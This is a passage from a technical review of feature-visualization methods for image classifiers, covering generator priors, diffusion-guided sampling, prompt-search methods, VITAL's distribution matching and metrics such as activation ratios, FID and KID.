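The generator can also produce poor pictures. Nguyen and colleagues found that the clipping in step 5 improved image quality substantially, which suggests that the generator produces worse images from codes unlike those of photographs. But clipping limits each number in the code separately, so it still allows combinations that never occur in the codes of photographs.

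### Appearance and activation

Nguyen and colleagues tuned $\lambda$, the step size and the number of steps to improve how the images looked. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016), Nguyen, Clune and colleagues later ran the same kind of search for much longer with a constant step size, and the images looked slightly worse. So part of the realism in the original paper came from stopping the search early.

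A conference reviewer of Nguyen and colleagues' paper asked how more recognizable images could help us understand the network, given that recognizability was uncorrelated with activation. Older methods with weaker priors might produce higher activations. The reviewer cited an auditory neuron in grasshoppers whose preferred sound is unlike anything in the animal's environment, and argued that we learn more from a neuron's response across natural inputs than from its single best input.

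The reviewer was right that a recognizable image doesn't indicate a strong response. However, the lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was measured across different neurons, and some neurons have higher activations than others on any input. Comparing several images generated for the same neuron would be more informative. If recognizability doesn't depend on activation, it may depend on how well the generator renders the subject.

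### Other networks and faces

Image quality also depended on how closely the visualized network resembled CaffeNet, the generator's encoder. With the same generator, Nguyen and colleagues got the best images for CaffeNet, worse ones for the 22-layer GoogLeNet and the worst for a 50-layer ResNet. But GoogLeNet and ResNet classify more accurately than CaffeNet, so a poor image of a ResNet unit does not mean that ResNet has learned less about the object.

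Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the generator may work better for networks that resemble its encoder, or that the gradient may degrade as it passes through a deeper network. In either case, the difference comes at least partly from the method, so comparing two architectures by their DGN-AM images is unreliable. In their survey, they add that different architectures often need different settings to produce the best images.

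The visualized network does not have to share the encoder's weights. Visualizing an AlexNet trained to classify 205 kinds of places produced convincing scenes, although the generator had been trained only on ImageNet. Images were less sharp for a heavily modified CaffeNet that classified human activities in video frames.

Within one architecture, the images did reflect how well the network had learned. Nguyen and colleagues trained one CaffeNet on 10 percent of ImageNet and another on 25 percent. These networks classified 20.2 and 31.5 percent of new photographs correctly, compared with 57.4 percent for a network trained on the full dataset. The images from the two weaker networks were recognizable but worse. All three networks had the same architecture and used the same generator, so the difference must come from what they had learned.

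For neurons in CaffeNet's intermediate layers, DGN-AM usually produced more realistic color and texture than the earlier method that starts from averaged photographs, but it rendered human and animal faces poorly. A distorted face from this generator is therefore weak evidence that the neuron responds to distorted faces, since the neuron may respond best to an ordinary face that the generator can't produce.

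A specialized generator has the opposite problem. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) searched the codes of StyleGAN2, a later generator trained here on faces, to visualize neurons in a classifier of celebrity photographs. This search always returns some kind of face, whatever the neuron responds to. The presence of a face is therefore not evidence that the neuron responds to faces, though differences between the faces for different neurons can be informative.

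### Does the network know whole objects?

Earlier visualizations of a bell pepper unit often showed pieces of pepper scattered across the image, so it was unclear whether the network had learned the shape of a whole pepper or only local cues such as shiny green skin. DGN-AM images often showed one complete object. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that even the last layer of the classifier captures a great deal of global structure, contrary to an earlier hypothesis that such networks often ignore it.

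Their own comparison of generators for four layers of CaffeNet, all used to visualize the same network, gives a reason for doubt. Codes from two convolutional layers, where each number describes a small region, typically produced repeated fragments. Codes from the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7, where each number draws on the whole image, produced much more coherent objects, so whether an object came out whole depended on the choice of code.

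Nguyen and colleagues explained that fully connected layers represent the number, location and size of objects, so the search can adjust all the pixels toward one shared layout. With a convolutional code, it has to adjust each region without information about whether the picture contains one robin or four. They also suggested that convolutional codes may be harder to search because they contain many more numbers. Their first explanation largely supports the objection that the code carries the global structure before the search begins.

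Because fc6 is a layer of CaffeNet, there is good reason to think that any structure in the code is structure CaffeNet has extracted from photographs. But the output units are two layers later and may ignore much of what fc6 represents. Suppose the generator inverted fc6 perfectly, so that running its picture through CaffeNet gave back exactly the same code. The search for a code that activates an output unit would then depend only on the last two layers, and the generator would illustrate the code it found. If the output unit ignored the position of an animal's legs, the picture could still show them in the right place.

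The actual generator is far from a perfect inverse. Dosovitskiy and Brox found that the distance between the fc6 activations of a photograph and those of its redrawing was 48 percent of the average distance between different photographs. CaffeNet's earlier layers therefore do influence the search, and the argument applies only in part.

Nguyen and colleagues also had supporting evidence, including tests on networks trained with altered images. In another experiment, they examined five classes whose visualizations had not shown a typical view of the object: school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest. Few training photographs in these classes showed a typical view, only 2 percent for the school bus and 18 percent for the cup. The share was often much higher for classes with better visualizations, such as table lamps (31 percent) and bramblings, a kind of finch (49 percent).

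For each of five classes, researchers moved the images showing typical views into a new class, then trained a network on all 1,005 classes. DGN-AM then drew an entire bus with wheels and windows for the new school bus class, and a dog standing on its feet for the new terrier class. Its images for the old classes were like those from before the split.

The generator was the same for both halves of each pair, so the composition reflects what the unit learned from its training photographs. The generator does not turn every response into a whole object. But the experiment does not show that the unit needs the whole arrangement. A unit trained on complete buses might respond to wheels and windows separately, and the generator might assemble them into a bus because it learned from photographs of buses.

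The same ambiguity affects smaller details. Nguyen and colleagues visualized a neuron that people had labeled a detector of television screens, and reported that it also responds to people on the screen. The people in the images may have come from the generator, since photographs of televisions often show people. Measuring the activation again with the screen blank would help determine whether the neuron responds to them. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged that with a powerful prior, it is unclear whether a feature in the image comes from the prior, the network or both.

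### Plug and Play Generative Networks

DGN-AM images of one unit tend to look alike. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, nearly every search ended in a close-up of a single plant against green, much like the class's natural exemplars. Nguyen and colleagues designed Plug and Play Generative Networks (PPGN) to produce more varied images by adding a learned prior over codes and a little noise. With the weights numbered as in the earlier update rule for images (the PPGN paper swaps the first two), each step is

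$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid G(h_t))}{\partial h_t} + \epsilon_2 \big(R(h_t) - h_t\big) + \text{noise}$$

The terms play the same roles as in that rule but act on the code $h$ instead of the pixels, and $\epsilon_3$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

In the second term, $R$ is a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove random noise from codes. Its correction $R(h) - h$ points toward more probable codes. If a number in the code has mean 0 and variance 1 and the added noise has variance 0.01, the best restoration of a noisy value of 2 is about 1.98. The correction of about −0.02 nearly equals the noise variance times the gradient of $\log p(h)$, which is −2 at that point. The approximation becomes exact as the noise shrinks, so the network provides the gradient of the prior without an explicit formula for the prior.

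A separate denoising network for codes barely improved on DGN-AM. A better version of $R$ generates an image from the code and runs it through the encoder to get a new code, so the second term pulls the original code toward the new one. The version with the best image quality used no noise in training, which departs from the theory behind the approximation.

For this version, Nguyen and colleagues set $\epsilon_1 = 1$, $\epsilon_2 = 10^{-5}$ and $\epsilon_3 = 10^{-17}$, again because the images looked best. They also varied the weight of the prior for the class "planetarium". With $\epsilon_2$ at zero, the search stayed at one image. With a small value, it moved from one planetarium to another. With too large a value, it drifted among generic images unrelated to planetariums, because the prior outweighed the class. More noise often made the images worse without making the search move faster.

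These weights fit the probabilistic interpretation poorly. Sampling images in proportion to their probability given the class would require equal weights on the two gradients and a matching amount of noise. Noise of $10^{-17}$ is too small to change a code value of ordinary size, even in double precision, so the other two terms must cause almost all the movement from image to image. How often PPGN draws a certain kind of planetarium is therefore weak evidence of how common that kind is.

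Even a perfect sampler would return images that look like random photographs of the class, with lawn mowers on grass as often as in real photographs. This is the desired result for an image generator, but it doesn't show whether the grass affects the unit's activation.

Nguyen and colleagues evaluated PPGN largely as an image generator. A separate classifier recognized the intended class in 59.6 percent of PPGN images, compared with 76.1 percent of real photographs and 10.1 percent of smaller images from an earlier generator. This comparison measures how recognizable the images are, not which parts of them affect the visualized network.

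PPGN's images for the class "volcano" that had a class probability of at least 0.97 included forests, glaciers, blue skies and night skies, so the classifier evidently does not need one particular sky to recognize a volcano. PPGN also produced varied images for an intermediate neuron that earlier research had identified as a face detector. These included human faces, dog faces, masks and houses whose windows resemble eye sockets. A generator has no obvious reason to group such houses with faces, so the grouping probably comes from the neuron.

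The name "plug and play" refers to swapping the classifier for another network without retraining the generator. With a captioning network in place of the classifier, PPGN turned some short descriptions into matching pictures, such as a red car or a blue one. It did badly on "people" and "giraffe", which are not among the generator's training categories. Some captions produced unrecognizable images that still scored highly, so restricting the search to a generator's range does not rule out adversarial images.

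### What came after these generators

Some researchers have gone back to optimizing pixels. *SALVE*, from December 2025, visualizes sparse autoencoder features without a generator, using total variation, an L2 penalty and random transformations. MACO and VITAL don't use generators either.

Some recent work still searches over codes. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* runs the ascent over Stable Diffusion's compressed representation, which restricts the search much less than fc6 does, since starting from random noise still led to high-frequency patterns. Other recent methods, including the sampler by Zhou and colleagues, use a diffusion model as the prior, which covers a much wider range of realistic images than the 2016 generators could produce.

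## Diffusion priors and distribution matching

A diffusion model makes an image gradually, so the unit being visualized can influence the image at every stage. Researchers train the model by mixing photographs with varying amounts of random noise and having it estimate the original photograph from each mixture. The trained model makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Different starting noise produces different images, which together approximate the distribution of the training photographs.

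With such a model, researchers can sample from $q_\beta$ instead of only finding its most probable image. This distribution multiplies each natural image's probability by a factor that grows with the unit's activation. Zhou and colleagues sample from it using energy-guided diffusion posterior sampling (EnergyDPS).

### How EnergyDPS guides the denoising

A partly denoised image $x_i$ is a mixture,

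$$x_i = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\;\varepsilon$$

where $x_0$ is a clean image and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The number $\bar\alpha_i$ is close to 0 when the image is almost pure noise and close to 1 when it is almost clean. Sampling proceeds as follows:

1. Start from pure noise.
2. Run the noisy image through the diffusion model and compute a prediction $\hat{x}_0$ of the clean image.
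3. Move the noisy image one step toward this prediction and add a little fresh noise, as in ordinary sampling.
4. Run the predicted clean image through the network under study and record the unit's activation.
5. Compute how the activation would change with each pixel of the noisy image. The gradient passes back through both networks.
6. Add a multiple of this gradient to the image from step 3. The multiple is proportional to the guidance strength $\beta$.
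7. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.

The method needs no training beyond that of the diffusion model, so the same model can serve for thousands of sparse autoencoder features.

The prior acts in step 3 and also through the gradient in step 5. The example unit responds only to mowers, which have a correlation of 0.8 with grass. In a very noisy image, the diffusion model uses grass as evidence of a mower, so adding grass raises the predicted amount of mower and therefore the activation. In the linear-Gaussian model, guidance adds 80 percent as much grass as mower when $\bar\alpha_i$ is 0.01, 59 percent when it is 0.5 and 2 percent when it is 0.99. Guidance therefore follows the prior's correlations early in sampling and the unit's own sensitivities later. Because a photograph's layout forms early, the prior influences the setting most.

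To sample exactly from $q_\beta$, step 6 would have to add the gradient of

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\beta s(x_0)) \mid x_i\big]$$

where the average is over all the clean images that the noisy one could turn into. EnergyDPS uses $\beta s(\hat{x}_0)$ instead, the activation on a single predicted image. For a linear unit and a Gaussian prior, the two gradients are the same. For real units they can differ considerably, because an early prediction is a blurry average of many possible photographs. If a noisy image could become either a cat or a car, a neuron that responds to both might hardly respond to the blend.

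Zhou and colleagues prove that sampling is exact with the correct gradient. They concede that EnergyDPS only approximates this gradient, because learning the correct one would take a separate network for each feature and guidance strength. They also switch off guidance whenever the activation exceeds a preset cap. This roughly amounts to giving images no extra weight for activation beyond the cap, another departure from $q_\beta$.

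They maximize a weighted sum of a feature's highest activation and its average activation over the image's 256 positions, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 and negative activations counted as zero. An activation of 16 at one position and zero elsewhere gives a score of 4.8, whereas 16 at every position gives 16. The score therefore favors images in which the feature recurs. According to the paper, this mixture gave less repetitive texture than the maximum alone, but viewers should still be cautious about treating repetition as a property of the feature.

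### Image quality at similar activation

The main experiment used features from an intermediate layer of DINOv3 and a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, a method that searches over text prompts, which Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues introduced in *Diffexplainer* (2024). They tuned each method to reach roughly the activation of a feature's top four ImageNet photographs, then scored the images with two automated measures of visual quality. The averages for 100 randomly chosen features with high activations were:

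| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, as they implemented it | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 |

Higher scores mean better quality. EnergyDPS scores clearly highest on QualiCLIP. On NRQM, it scores about the same as DiffExplainer and well above MACO. The paper's text mistakenly reverses the two, describing the NRQM score as comparable to MACO's and higher than DiffExplainer's.

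NRQM also varies a lot between features. MACO scored 8.16 on one and 3.76 on another. The QualiCLIP result depends on the layer. In a later layer, EnergyDPS and MACO were almost equal (0.4283 and 0.4274), although EnergyDPS kept a large lead on NRQM.

Neither measure depends on the unit, so a sharp picture of an irrelevant object would score well. The comparison is good evidence that a diffusion prior gives better-looking images at a similar activation, but not that the extra detail is related to the feature.

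The MACO baseline also has a problem. The paper's appendix expands the name as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization" and describes 1,000 steps of gradient ascent directly on the pixels, with random transformations for stability. The published method is magnitude-constrained optimization, which fixes the Fourier magnitudes and adjusts only the phases, as Görgün and colleagues also describe it. The appendix cites the published paper, so the error may be only in the description. But Zhou and colleagues report frequent high-frequency artifacts in the images from activation maximization, which would be surprising if the magnitudes had stayed at their natural values. Until someone checks the code, the scores in the first row are better read as those of a pixel-based method than of MACO.

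The better-looking images take moderately longer to generate. On one high-end graphics processor, EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image, compared with 48 for the MACO baseline and 217 for DiffExplainer.

### Changing the guidance strength

In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues varied the guidance strength for feature 81, which seems to respond to heart shapes. They generated 2,000 images without guidance as a reference set, then 2,000 at each of three guidance strengths. They measured the difference between sets with the kernel inception distance (KID), which compares the activations that two sets of images produce in a standard classifier.

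| Images | Mean activation | KID from the reference set |
|---|---|---|
| Second unguided set | 0.001 | 0.32 |
| Weak guidance | 6.17 | 29.7 |
| Medium guidance | 10.28 | 49.47 |
| Strong guidance | 16.17 | 64.66 |

The 0.32 comes only from chance differences between two unguided sets, so even weak guidance changes the images far more than chance does. The steady rise agrees with the theory, in which a higher mean activation requires a larger departure from the prior.

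But KID measures only the size of the change. Some increase is desirable, since real photographs of hearts also differ from a random collection of images, but artifacts from guidance would increase KID too. A useful comparison would be the KID between the reference set and the feature's natural exemplars. If the guided images were much further from the reference set than photographs with the same activation, the excess would have to come from something other than the feature.

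Looking at images across activation levels can be more informative. For another feature, images with low activations mostly showed green surfaces with line markings, like a tennis court, and often had no clear ball. As the activation rose, a tennis ball appeared consistently, while the surroundings became more varied. In the linear-Gaussian model, the court would have grown in proportion to the ball. The court's decline suggests that it activates the feature moderately on its own but is unnecessary once there is a prominent ball. Someone who saw only the images with the highest activations would miss the feature's response to courts. Zhou and colleagues chose this single example for illustration.

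Guidance can also lower a unit's activation. *DiG-IN* (2023) used a diffusion model to edit photographs to raise or lower the activation of a neuron in a classifier's last layer. For a neuron that contributes to the class "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand to the background, and lowering it removed the sand. For a neuron linked to "prairie chicken", the edits added and removed dry grass in the same way.

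Such pairs rule out some explanations that a single image can't. If the neuron responded to crabs and the prior supplied the sand, lowering the activation should have changed the crab too. However, the pairs can't distinguish between two background elements that always occur together, because the prior would add or remove both.

### Adding a text objective at equal activation

Zhou and colleagues also tested how much an image can change while the activation stays about the same. They added a second reward to EnergyDPS, so that the target distribution became

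$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, \exp\big(\beta s(x) + \eta f(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ measures how well the image matches a text, according to CLIP, a network that relates images to descriptions, and $\eta$ is the weight of this reward. The text described a great white shark swimming near the surface of a clear blue ocean. The feature itself had no particular connection to sharks. Four of the resulting images had these scores:

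| Image | Feature activation | Match with the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.80 | 4.21 |
| 2 | 16.67 | 10.14 |
| 3 | 17.74 | 31.34 |
| 4 | 16.07 | 40.80 |

The activation stayed between 16 and 18, but the content changed greatly as the images matched the text better. When the second reward was instead pixel-by-pixel closeness to a chosen reference image, increasing its weight made the images resemble the reference, with roughly the same activation as before.

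Images with equal activation can therefore differ in content. Zhou and colleagues use this result to criticize methods that add a class label or text to the objective, since the added goal can dominate the image. The argument also applies to their own method, because the diffusion prior adds a term, $\log p(x)$, to the exponent of the target distribution, just as the text does. If a prompt for a shark can fill the image without lowering the activation, then whatever an ImageNet model tends to generate can do the same. They acknowledge that the explanations depend on the prior, and they tried a prior trained only on faces.

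The same result weakens the case for comparing methods at matched activation. Because average activations on the 100 features are similar, no method gains an advantage from weaker activation, but the three sets of images could still suggest different things about what the features respond to.

The experiment could also help identify what drives a feature. Anything the text changes without affecting the activation is probably unnecessary for it, and anything that remains in all the images is a candidate for the cause. Using many different texts should reduce the number of candidates. However, guidance may keep the activation high through texture too faint for viewers to notice, in which case the images would have no relevant visible content in common.

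### Searching over text prompts

EnergyDPS adjusts the image during denoising. DiffExplainer leaves the denoising alone and adjusts the text prompt given to Stable Diffusion, or a similar model. With $G(t, z)$ for the image that the model makes from prompt $t$ and starting noise $z$, it looks for

$$t^{*} = \arg\max_t \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[s(G(t,z))\big]$$

The prompt is a list of vectors, some of which correspond to fixed words, such as "a picture of". The others are free to take any value, so they need not correspond to words. At each step of the search, the program draws new starting noise, makes an image, measures the activation and adjusts the free vectors. Pennisi and colleagues found that when they used the same noise at every step, the resulting prompt worked only for that noise. With fresh noise, the final prompt defines a distribution of images that activate the unit, which they call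 an explanation distribution. To keep the computation manageable, they used a diffusion model that needs fewer than ten denoising steps.

Pennisi and colleagues presented DiffExplainer in 2024 as an improvement on the generator of Nguyen and colleagues, which can only produce images like those in its training data. For the "bee" output of CaffeNet, the earlier generator produced images of bees, while DiffExplainer produced images of flowers. For "dog sled", DiffExplainer generated dogs, snow and trees, and for "flagpole" it generated the flag of the United States. Pennisi and colleagues concluded that the earlier generator may hide a classifier's reliance on context.

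If CaffeNet confidently classifies an image of flowers as a bee, it doesn't need a bee in the image to make that classification. Flowers may still activate the unit less than bees do, because the search may have stopped at a local maximum. Pennisi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, reporting that their method gets stuck for some random seeds and produces unclear images. The method is also limited by its generator's training data, although Stable Diffusion's data covers far more than the older generator's.

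They also used DiffExplainer to decide whether a feature near the classifier's output responds to the object in a class or to its surroundings. For each feature, they searched for a prompt that raised both the feature and the class output, then measured how much of the resulting image the object occupied. They included the class output because one feature can contribute to several classes, so raising the feature alone might produce images of an object from another class.

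Pennisi and colleagues compared the results with human annotations of the five most important features in each of 90 classes. For animals and other living things, agreement exceeded 80 percent in classes where all five features were of the same type, and it was also high for inanimate objects. In classes with mixed types, agreement fell to about 50 percent. They attribute the drop to errors in the annotations.

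The class objective may be a better explanation. If it determined most of the image, all five features of a class would give similar pictures and receive the same answer. Agreement could then be high when the five features have the same type. In the mixed classes, which contained equal numbers of object and context features overall, giving the same answer for every feature would be right exactly half the time. The situation is the same as in the shark experiment, with a class in place of the text.

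### From vectors to words

Because the free vectors in DiffExplainer need not correspond to words, a user can't read the optimized prompt. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, restricted the search to real words. Their method starts from a sentence with blanks:

1. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, proposes words for the blanks. A set of adjustable vectors in front of the sentence influences its choice.
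2. The program selects one word per blank, using an approximation that lets gradients pass through the choice.
3. Stable Diffusion makes an image from the completed sentence.
4. The classifier processes the image, and the program records the activation of the target.
5. The gradient passes back through all these networks to the adjustable vectors, which are the only thing that changes.

This path is so long that the gradient was often too weak for the search to converge. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore keep a record of how well each word has worked in each blank. The program uses the word with the best average so far as a target for BERT, which gives the vectors a second gradient through a much shorter path. Averaging keeps one image that scores well by chance from making a poor word the target.

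They tested prompts on 30 ImageNet classes. In half of these the classifier relied mainly on context, and in the other half on the object itself. The table gives the average number of images, out of 100 per class, that activated the intended class:

| Prompt | Context classes | Object classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 |
| DEXTER, one word | 34.0 | 53.9 |
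| DEXTER, several words | 63.0 | 87.9 |
| DEXTER, several words, no word record | 15.5 | 8.1 |

For object classes, the full search did little better than the class name alone. It helped more with context classes, where it found words for surroundings that the name alone does not reliably produce. Carnemolla and colleagues also started the search from misleading words, such as "lion" for the tiger class, and it still recovered features relevant to the intended class.

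The poor results for one-word prompts partly reflect failed searches. Many class names are single words, so a perfect search would often have found the class name or a better prompt. In the object classes, the actual search fell more than 30 images short of the class names.

### What a prompt can express

A class output usually has a name, which is a good starting point for a prompt. An internal feature may respond to a kind of mesh, a curve at a certain angle or two unrelated things at once. Zhou and colleagues argue that prompts are a bottleneck in such cases. If $q$ is any distribution of images that a prompt can produce, and its mean activation is at least that of $q_\beta$, then

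$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \;\geq\; \mathrm{KL}(q_\beta \,\|\, p) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_\beta)$$

The prompt's images must therefore be further from natural images than those from $q_\beta$, by at least the divergence between $q$ and $q_\beta$. The inequality follows from the identity used earlier to derive $q_\beta$. But it holds for any restricted set of distributions, including those from a generator, and it does not show how large the extra divergence is for prompts. The extra divergence would be zero if some prompt produced $q_\beta$.

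Zhou and colleagues ran DEXTER on feature 9863, which seems to respond to wing-like shapes. DEXTER's best image reached an activation of only 1.4, compared with about 15 for the other methods. They suggest that no combination of ordinary words describes the feature closely enough.

DiffExplainer reached 16.53 on the same feature, so a diffusion model guided by a prompt can generate images that activate it strongly. Either no suitable words exist or DEXTER failed to find them. One could test this by writing captions for the feature's natural exemplars, generating images from the captions and measuring their activation. High activation would mean that suitable words exist and DEXTER missed them. The result of 1.4 is weak evidence about the limits of language, because it comes from a single feature and a method that Zhou and colleagues found unstable in this setting.

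High activation doesn't show that DiffExplainer's images are faithful either. Across the 100 features, their content often differed from that of the natural exemplars and the other two methods' images. Perhaps the prompt selected a scene that happens to contain the right texture, along with much else that Stable Diffusion associates with the scene. The free vectors may also allow adversarial solutions, since they can take values that no caption produced in training.

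### VITAL and the statistics of reference photographs

VITAL, which Görgün and colleagues introduced in 2025, also relies on a distribution, but one of activations in earlier layers. Without using a diffusion model, it adjusts the pixels of a single image until these activations have the same distribution as on a set of reference photographs, instead of maximizing the unit's activation.

For each channel, the method compares the sorted activations. Suppose a channel has the values 3, 0, 5 and 1 at four positions in the current image, and the values 2, 8, 4 and 0 in a reference photograph. The steps are:

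1. Sort the reference values, which gives 0, 2, 4 and 8. With several references, average the sorted lists.
2. Assign these values to positions in the current image by rank. The largest current value, 5, gets the target 8, and the others get their targets in the same way. The targets for 3, 0, 5 and 1 are thus 4, 0, 8 and 2.
3. Compute the mean squared difference between the current values and their targets, here $(1 + 0 + 9 + 1)/4 = 2.75$.
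4. Add up these differences over channels and layers, and change the pixels to reduce the total.

Matching the distribution of each channel's activations to that of reference images discourages the repeated patterns common in activation maximization. If a channel for eyes is active at 2 percent of positions in the references, an image covered in eyes gives a large error. But the comparison ignores where activations occur, so an eye in the wrong place causes no error in the eye channel. Only channels that respond to larger arrangements can correct it.

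For units inside the network, VITAL also weights activations by their relevance to the unit. It computes relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the unit's activation among the activations in the previous layer according to how much each contributed, then repeats this backward through the network. In one example, the target neuron responds to ears. On a photograph of an animal, one earlier channel responds strongly to the ears and another to the background, but only the first is relevant to the target. Multiplying activations by relevance before the comparison largely removes the background from the final image.

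As additional priors in VITAL, Görgün and colleagues shift the image at random, add small penalties on total variation and pixel size, and fade out regions that the optimization hardly changed. Matching only early layers gives mostly color and texture, while later layers add shapes and more high-frequency noise.

### Whether the references make the result circular

For an internal unit, the references are typically the 50 image patches from the training photographs that activate it most, with at most one patch per photograph. The resulting image therefore summarizes those patches as the network's earlier layers represent them. It can't independently confirm an interpretation of the unit based on the same patches, and a close resemblance to them shows only that the optimization worked.

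The summary can still add information, because the relevance weights separate the parts of the patches that drive the unit from parts that only appear alongside them, which a viewer can't do by looking at the patches. The method's faithfulness therefore depends largely on how accurate the weights are. If propagation wrongly assigned relevance to grass, and grass appeared in most of the patches, the image would contain grass.

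The problem is more serious for class outputs, where the references are 50 random training photographs with the class label. The standard version also leaves out the relevance weights, so the objective doesn't depend on the output unit. Scrambling the weights between the last hidden layer and the class outputs would not change VITAL's target for an ambulance image, because the photographs and earlier layers would stay the same. The resulting image can show how the network represents ambulances, but not which parts of that representation the ambulance output uses.

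When Görgün and colleagues added relevance weights for class outputs, the image for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, kept only the cap and the color of the spore print. They describe this as a trade-off between a picture people can interpret and one that is faithful to the network's reasoning, and their standard class images favor interpretability.

Several of their experiments address the dependence on references:

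- Photographs from the test set worked nearly as well as training photographs.
- Quality leveled off at about 50 references.
- When they added 5, 10 or 20 photographs from outside the class, the images became gradually worse but remained better than those of earlier methods.
- With random references, chosen by neither class nor activation, the images were incoherent.

The test-set result is good evidence against the suspicion that VITAL merely reproduces the network's training photographs. The other results do not remove the circularity, and the last two confirm that the image depends on the references. A more direct test would keep the references fixed and change the unit. If the relevance weights work, visualizing an ear neuron and a grass neuron with the same photographs of animals on grass should produce different images.

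Relying on photographs would give VITAL an advantage with the circuit that Geirhos and colleagues built, which responds to feathers in photographs but makes activation maximization produce a donut. VITAL would choose its references by the circuit's response to photographs, so it would start from images of feathers.

Averaging the sorted activations is a problem for units that respond to several things. One channel in ResNet50 responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies, and its average reference would resemble neither. For such units, Görgün and colleagues cluster the patches and make an image for each cluster, which gives separate pictures of a burrito and a dog. The clustering determines the number of images, as it does for the facets that Nguyen and colleagues visualized in 2016.

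They also report that scenes with complex spatial arrangements, such as those for "vacuum cleaner" and "ambulance", are hard to interpret, and that images of a Persian cat and a husky had unrealistic structure. They attribute the loss of local detail to distribution matching. For one vision transformer, the images for "scorpion" and "water snake" did not clearly show either animal. They consider diffusion models a promising way to make the images more realistic, as long as artifacts from the diffusion model do not make the images less faithful to the network under study.

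## Scores for activation, realism and internal processing

Zhou and colleagues compared methods at similar activations and scored how good the images looked. Neither the activation nor the image-quality score shows whether a background came from the unit or from the diffusion model. Researchers have proposed several other automated scores, which can cover thousands of images without human judges. The usefulness of each score depends on whether content that comes only from the prior would change it, and in which direction.

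### Activation relative to photographs

Units differ in scale, so a raw activation is hard to interpret. A common remedy is to divide it by the highest activation in a collection $D$ of photographs:

$$r(x) = \frac{s(x)}{\max_{x' \in D} s(x')}$$

A ratio far above 1 means that the image activates the unit much more than any photograph in the collection does, but it doesn't show why. If the unit is linear, raising the contrast of an image raises the activation without changing the content, so the image exaggerates something that also activates the unit in photographs. If the unit is nonlinear, the search may have found a pattern that plays no part in the response to photographs. Both cases can give the same ratio. In Stable Diffusion, both readable and unreadable images reached about three times the normal maximum.

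The ratio also depends on the size of the collection. If activations were Gaussian, the highest activation among 1,000 photographs would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest among a million about 4.9. An image with an activation 10 standard deviations above the mean would have a ratio of 3.1 with the smaller collection and 2.1 with the larger.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, compared an optimized image with a photograph. TRIBE v2 predicts activity at about 20,000 points on the surface of the human brain from the features that a video network, V-JEPA 2, computes. One of the units they visualized was the average prediction for the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other objects. Maximizing this prediction alone tends to raise the predictions for many regions at once,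 so they subtracted the average prediction for the rest of the cortex from the objective. They ran 3,000 steps of ascent from each of five random starts.

All five images contained facial features. The main optimized image had a predicted activation of 0.339 in the face area, about four times the 0.080 predicted for a portrait photograph. The predictions were 0.039 for a drawing of a face and −0.020 for random noise.

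The factor of four is not robust. It comes from a single photograph, and another portrait might have done better. It also depends on where zero is set, because TRIBE v2 gives its predictions in standardized units, where zero represents average activity rather than no response. The ratio is 3.6 when measured from the value for random noise, and would be 9.6 if zero were 0.05 higher. The difference between the two images is about a quarter of a standard deviation wherever zero is set, so differences are safer than ratios for any unit without a natural zero.

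Another ratio in the same paper is even less stable. Bladon and Bent divide the activation of the target area by the average over the other areas, and report that this selectivity rose from 3.6 to 13.3 when the search began at a low resolution. The formula gives about 55 for their main face image and the six other areas they visualized, because positive and negative predictions nearly cancel in the average.

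A color version of the face reached 0.343, almost the same as the gray one, but had fine texture over the face. Bladon and Bent attribute part of its activation to the texture and consider the gray image's score a better measure of the response to a face. The clearest face they obtained did not have the highest activation. Limiting the search to gray images made of coarse waves is a strong prior, although they describe their approach as free of priors. This prior doesn't favor faces over other objects, so the facial features must come from the two networks.

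Visualizations don't always activate a unit more than photographs do. In 2023 Geirhos and colleagues found that visualizations activated units much more than photographs did in an ordinary ResNet-50. The gap was smaller in an adversarially trained version, where some photographs activated a unit slightly more than its visualization did. In 2025 Görgün and colleagues compared visualizations of 90 neurons inside ResNet-50 with the 50 photographs that activate each neuron most. They report the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen visualization activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen one of those photographs. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for ascent in Fourier coordinates and 0.26 for MACO.

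The two methods that maximize activation usually produced images that activated the neuron less than the natural exemplars did. One possible reason is that both methods raised the activation on enlarged crops, which covered about a quarter of the image on average, and the whole image may activate the neuron less.

### FID and KID

The usual scores for realism compare two sets of images. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) runs both sets through a trained classifier, typically Inception v3, and records the activations of a late layer. It treats each set of activations as Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and computes

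$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\Big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\,(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\Big)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. Lower scores mean greater similarity.

KID uses the same activations but doesn't assume that they are Gaussian. It measures the similarity of two activation vectors $a$ and $b$, each with $d$ numbers, as

$$k(a, b) = \Big(\frac{a \cdot b}{d} + 1\Big)^3$$

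KID is the average similarity within the first set plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the two sets. FID comes out too high when the sets are small, whereas the usual estimate of KID does not have this bias.

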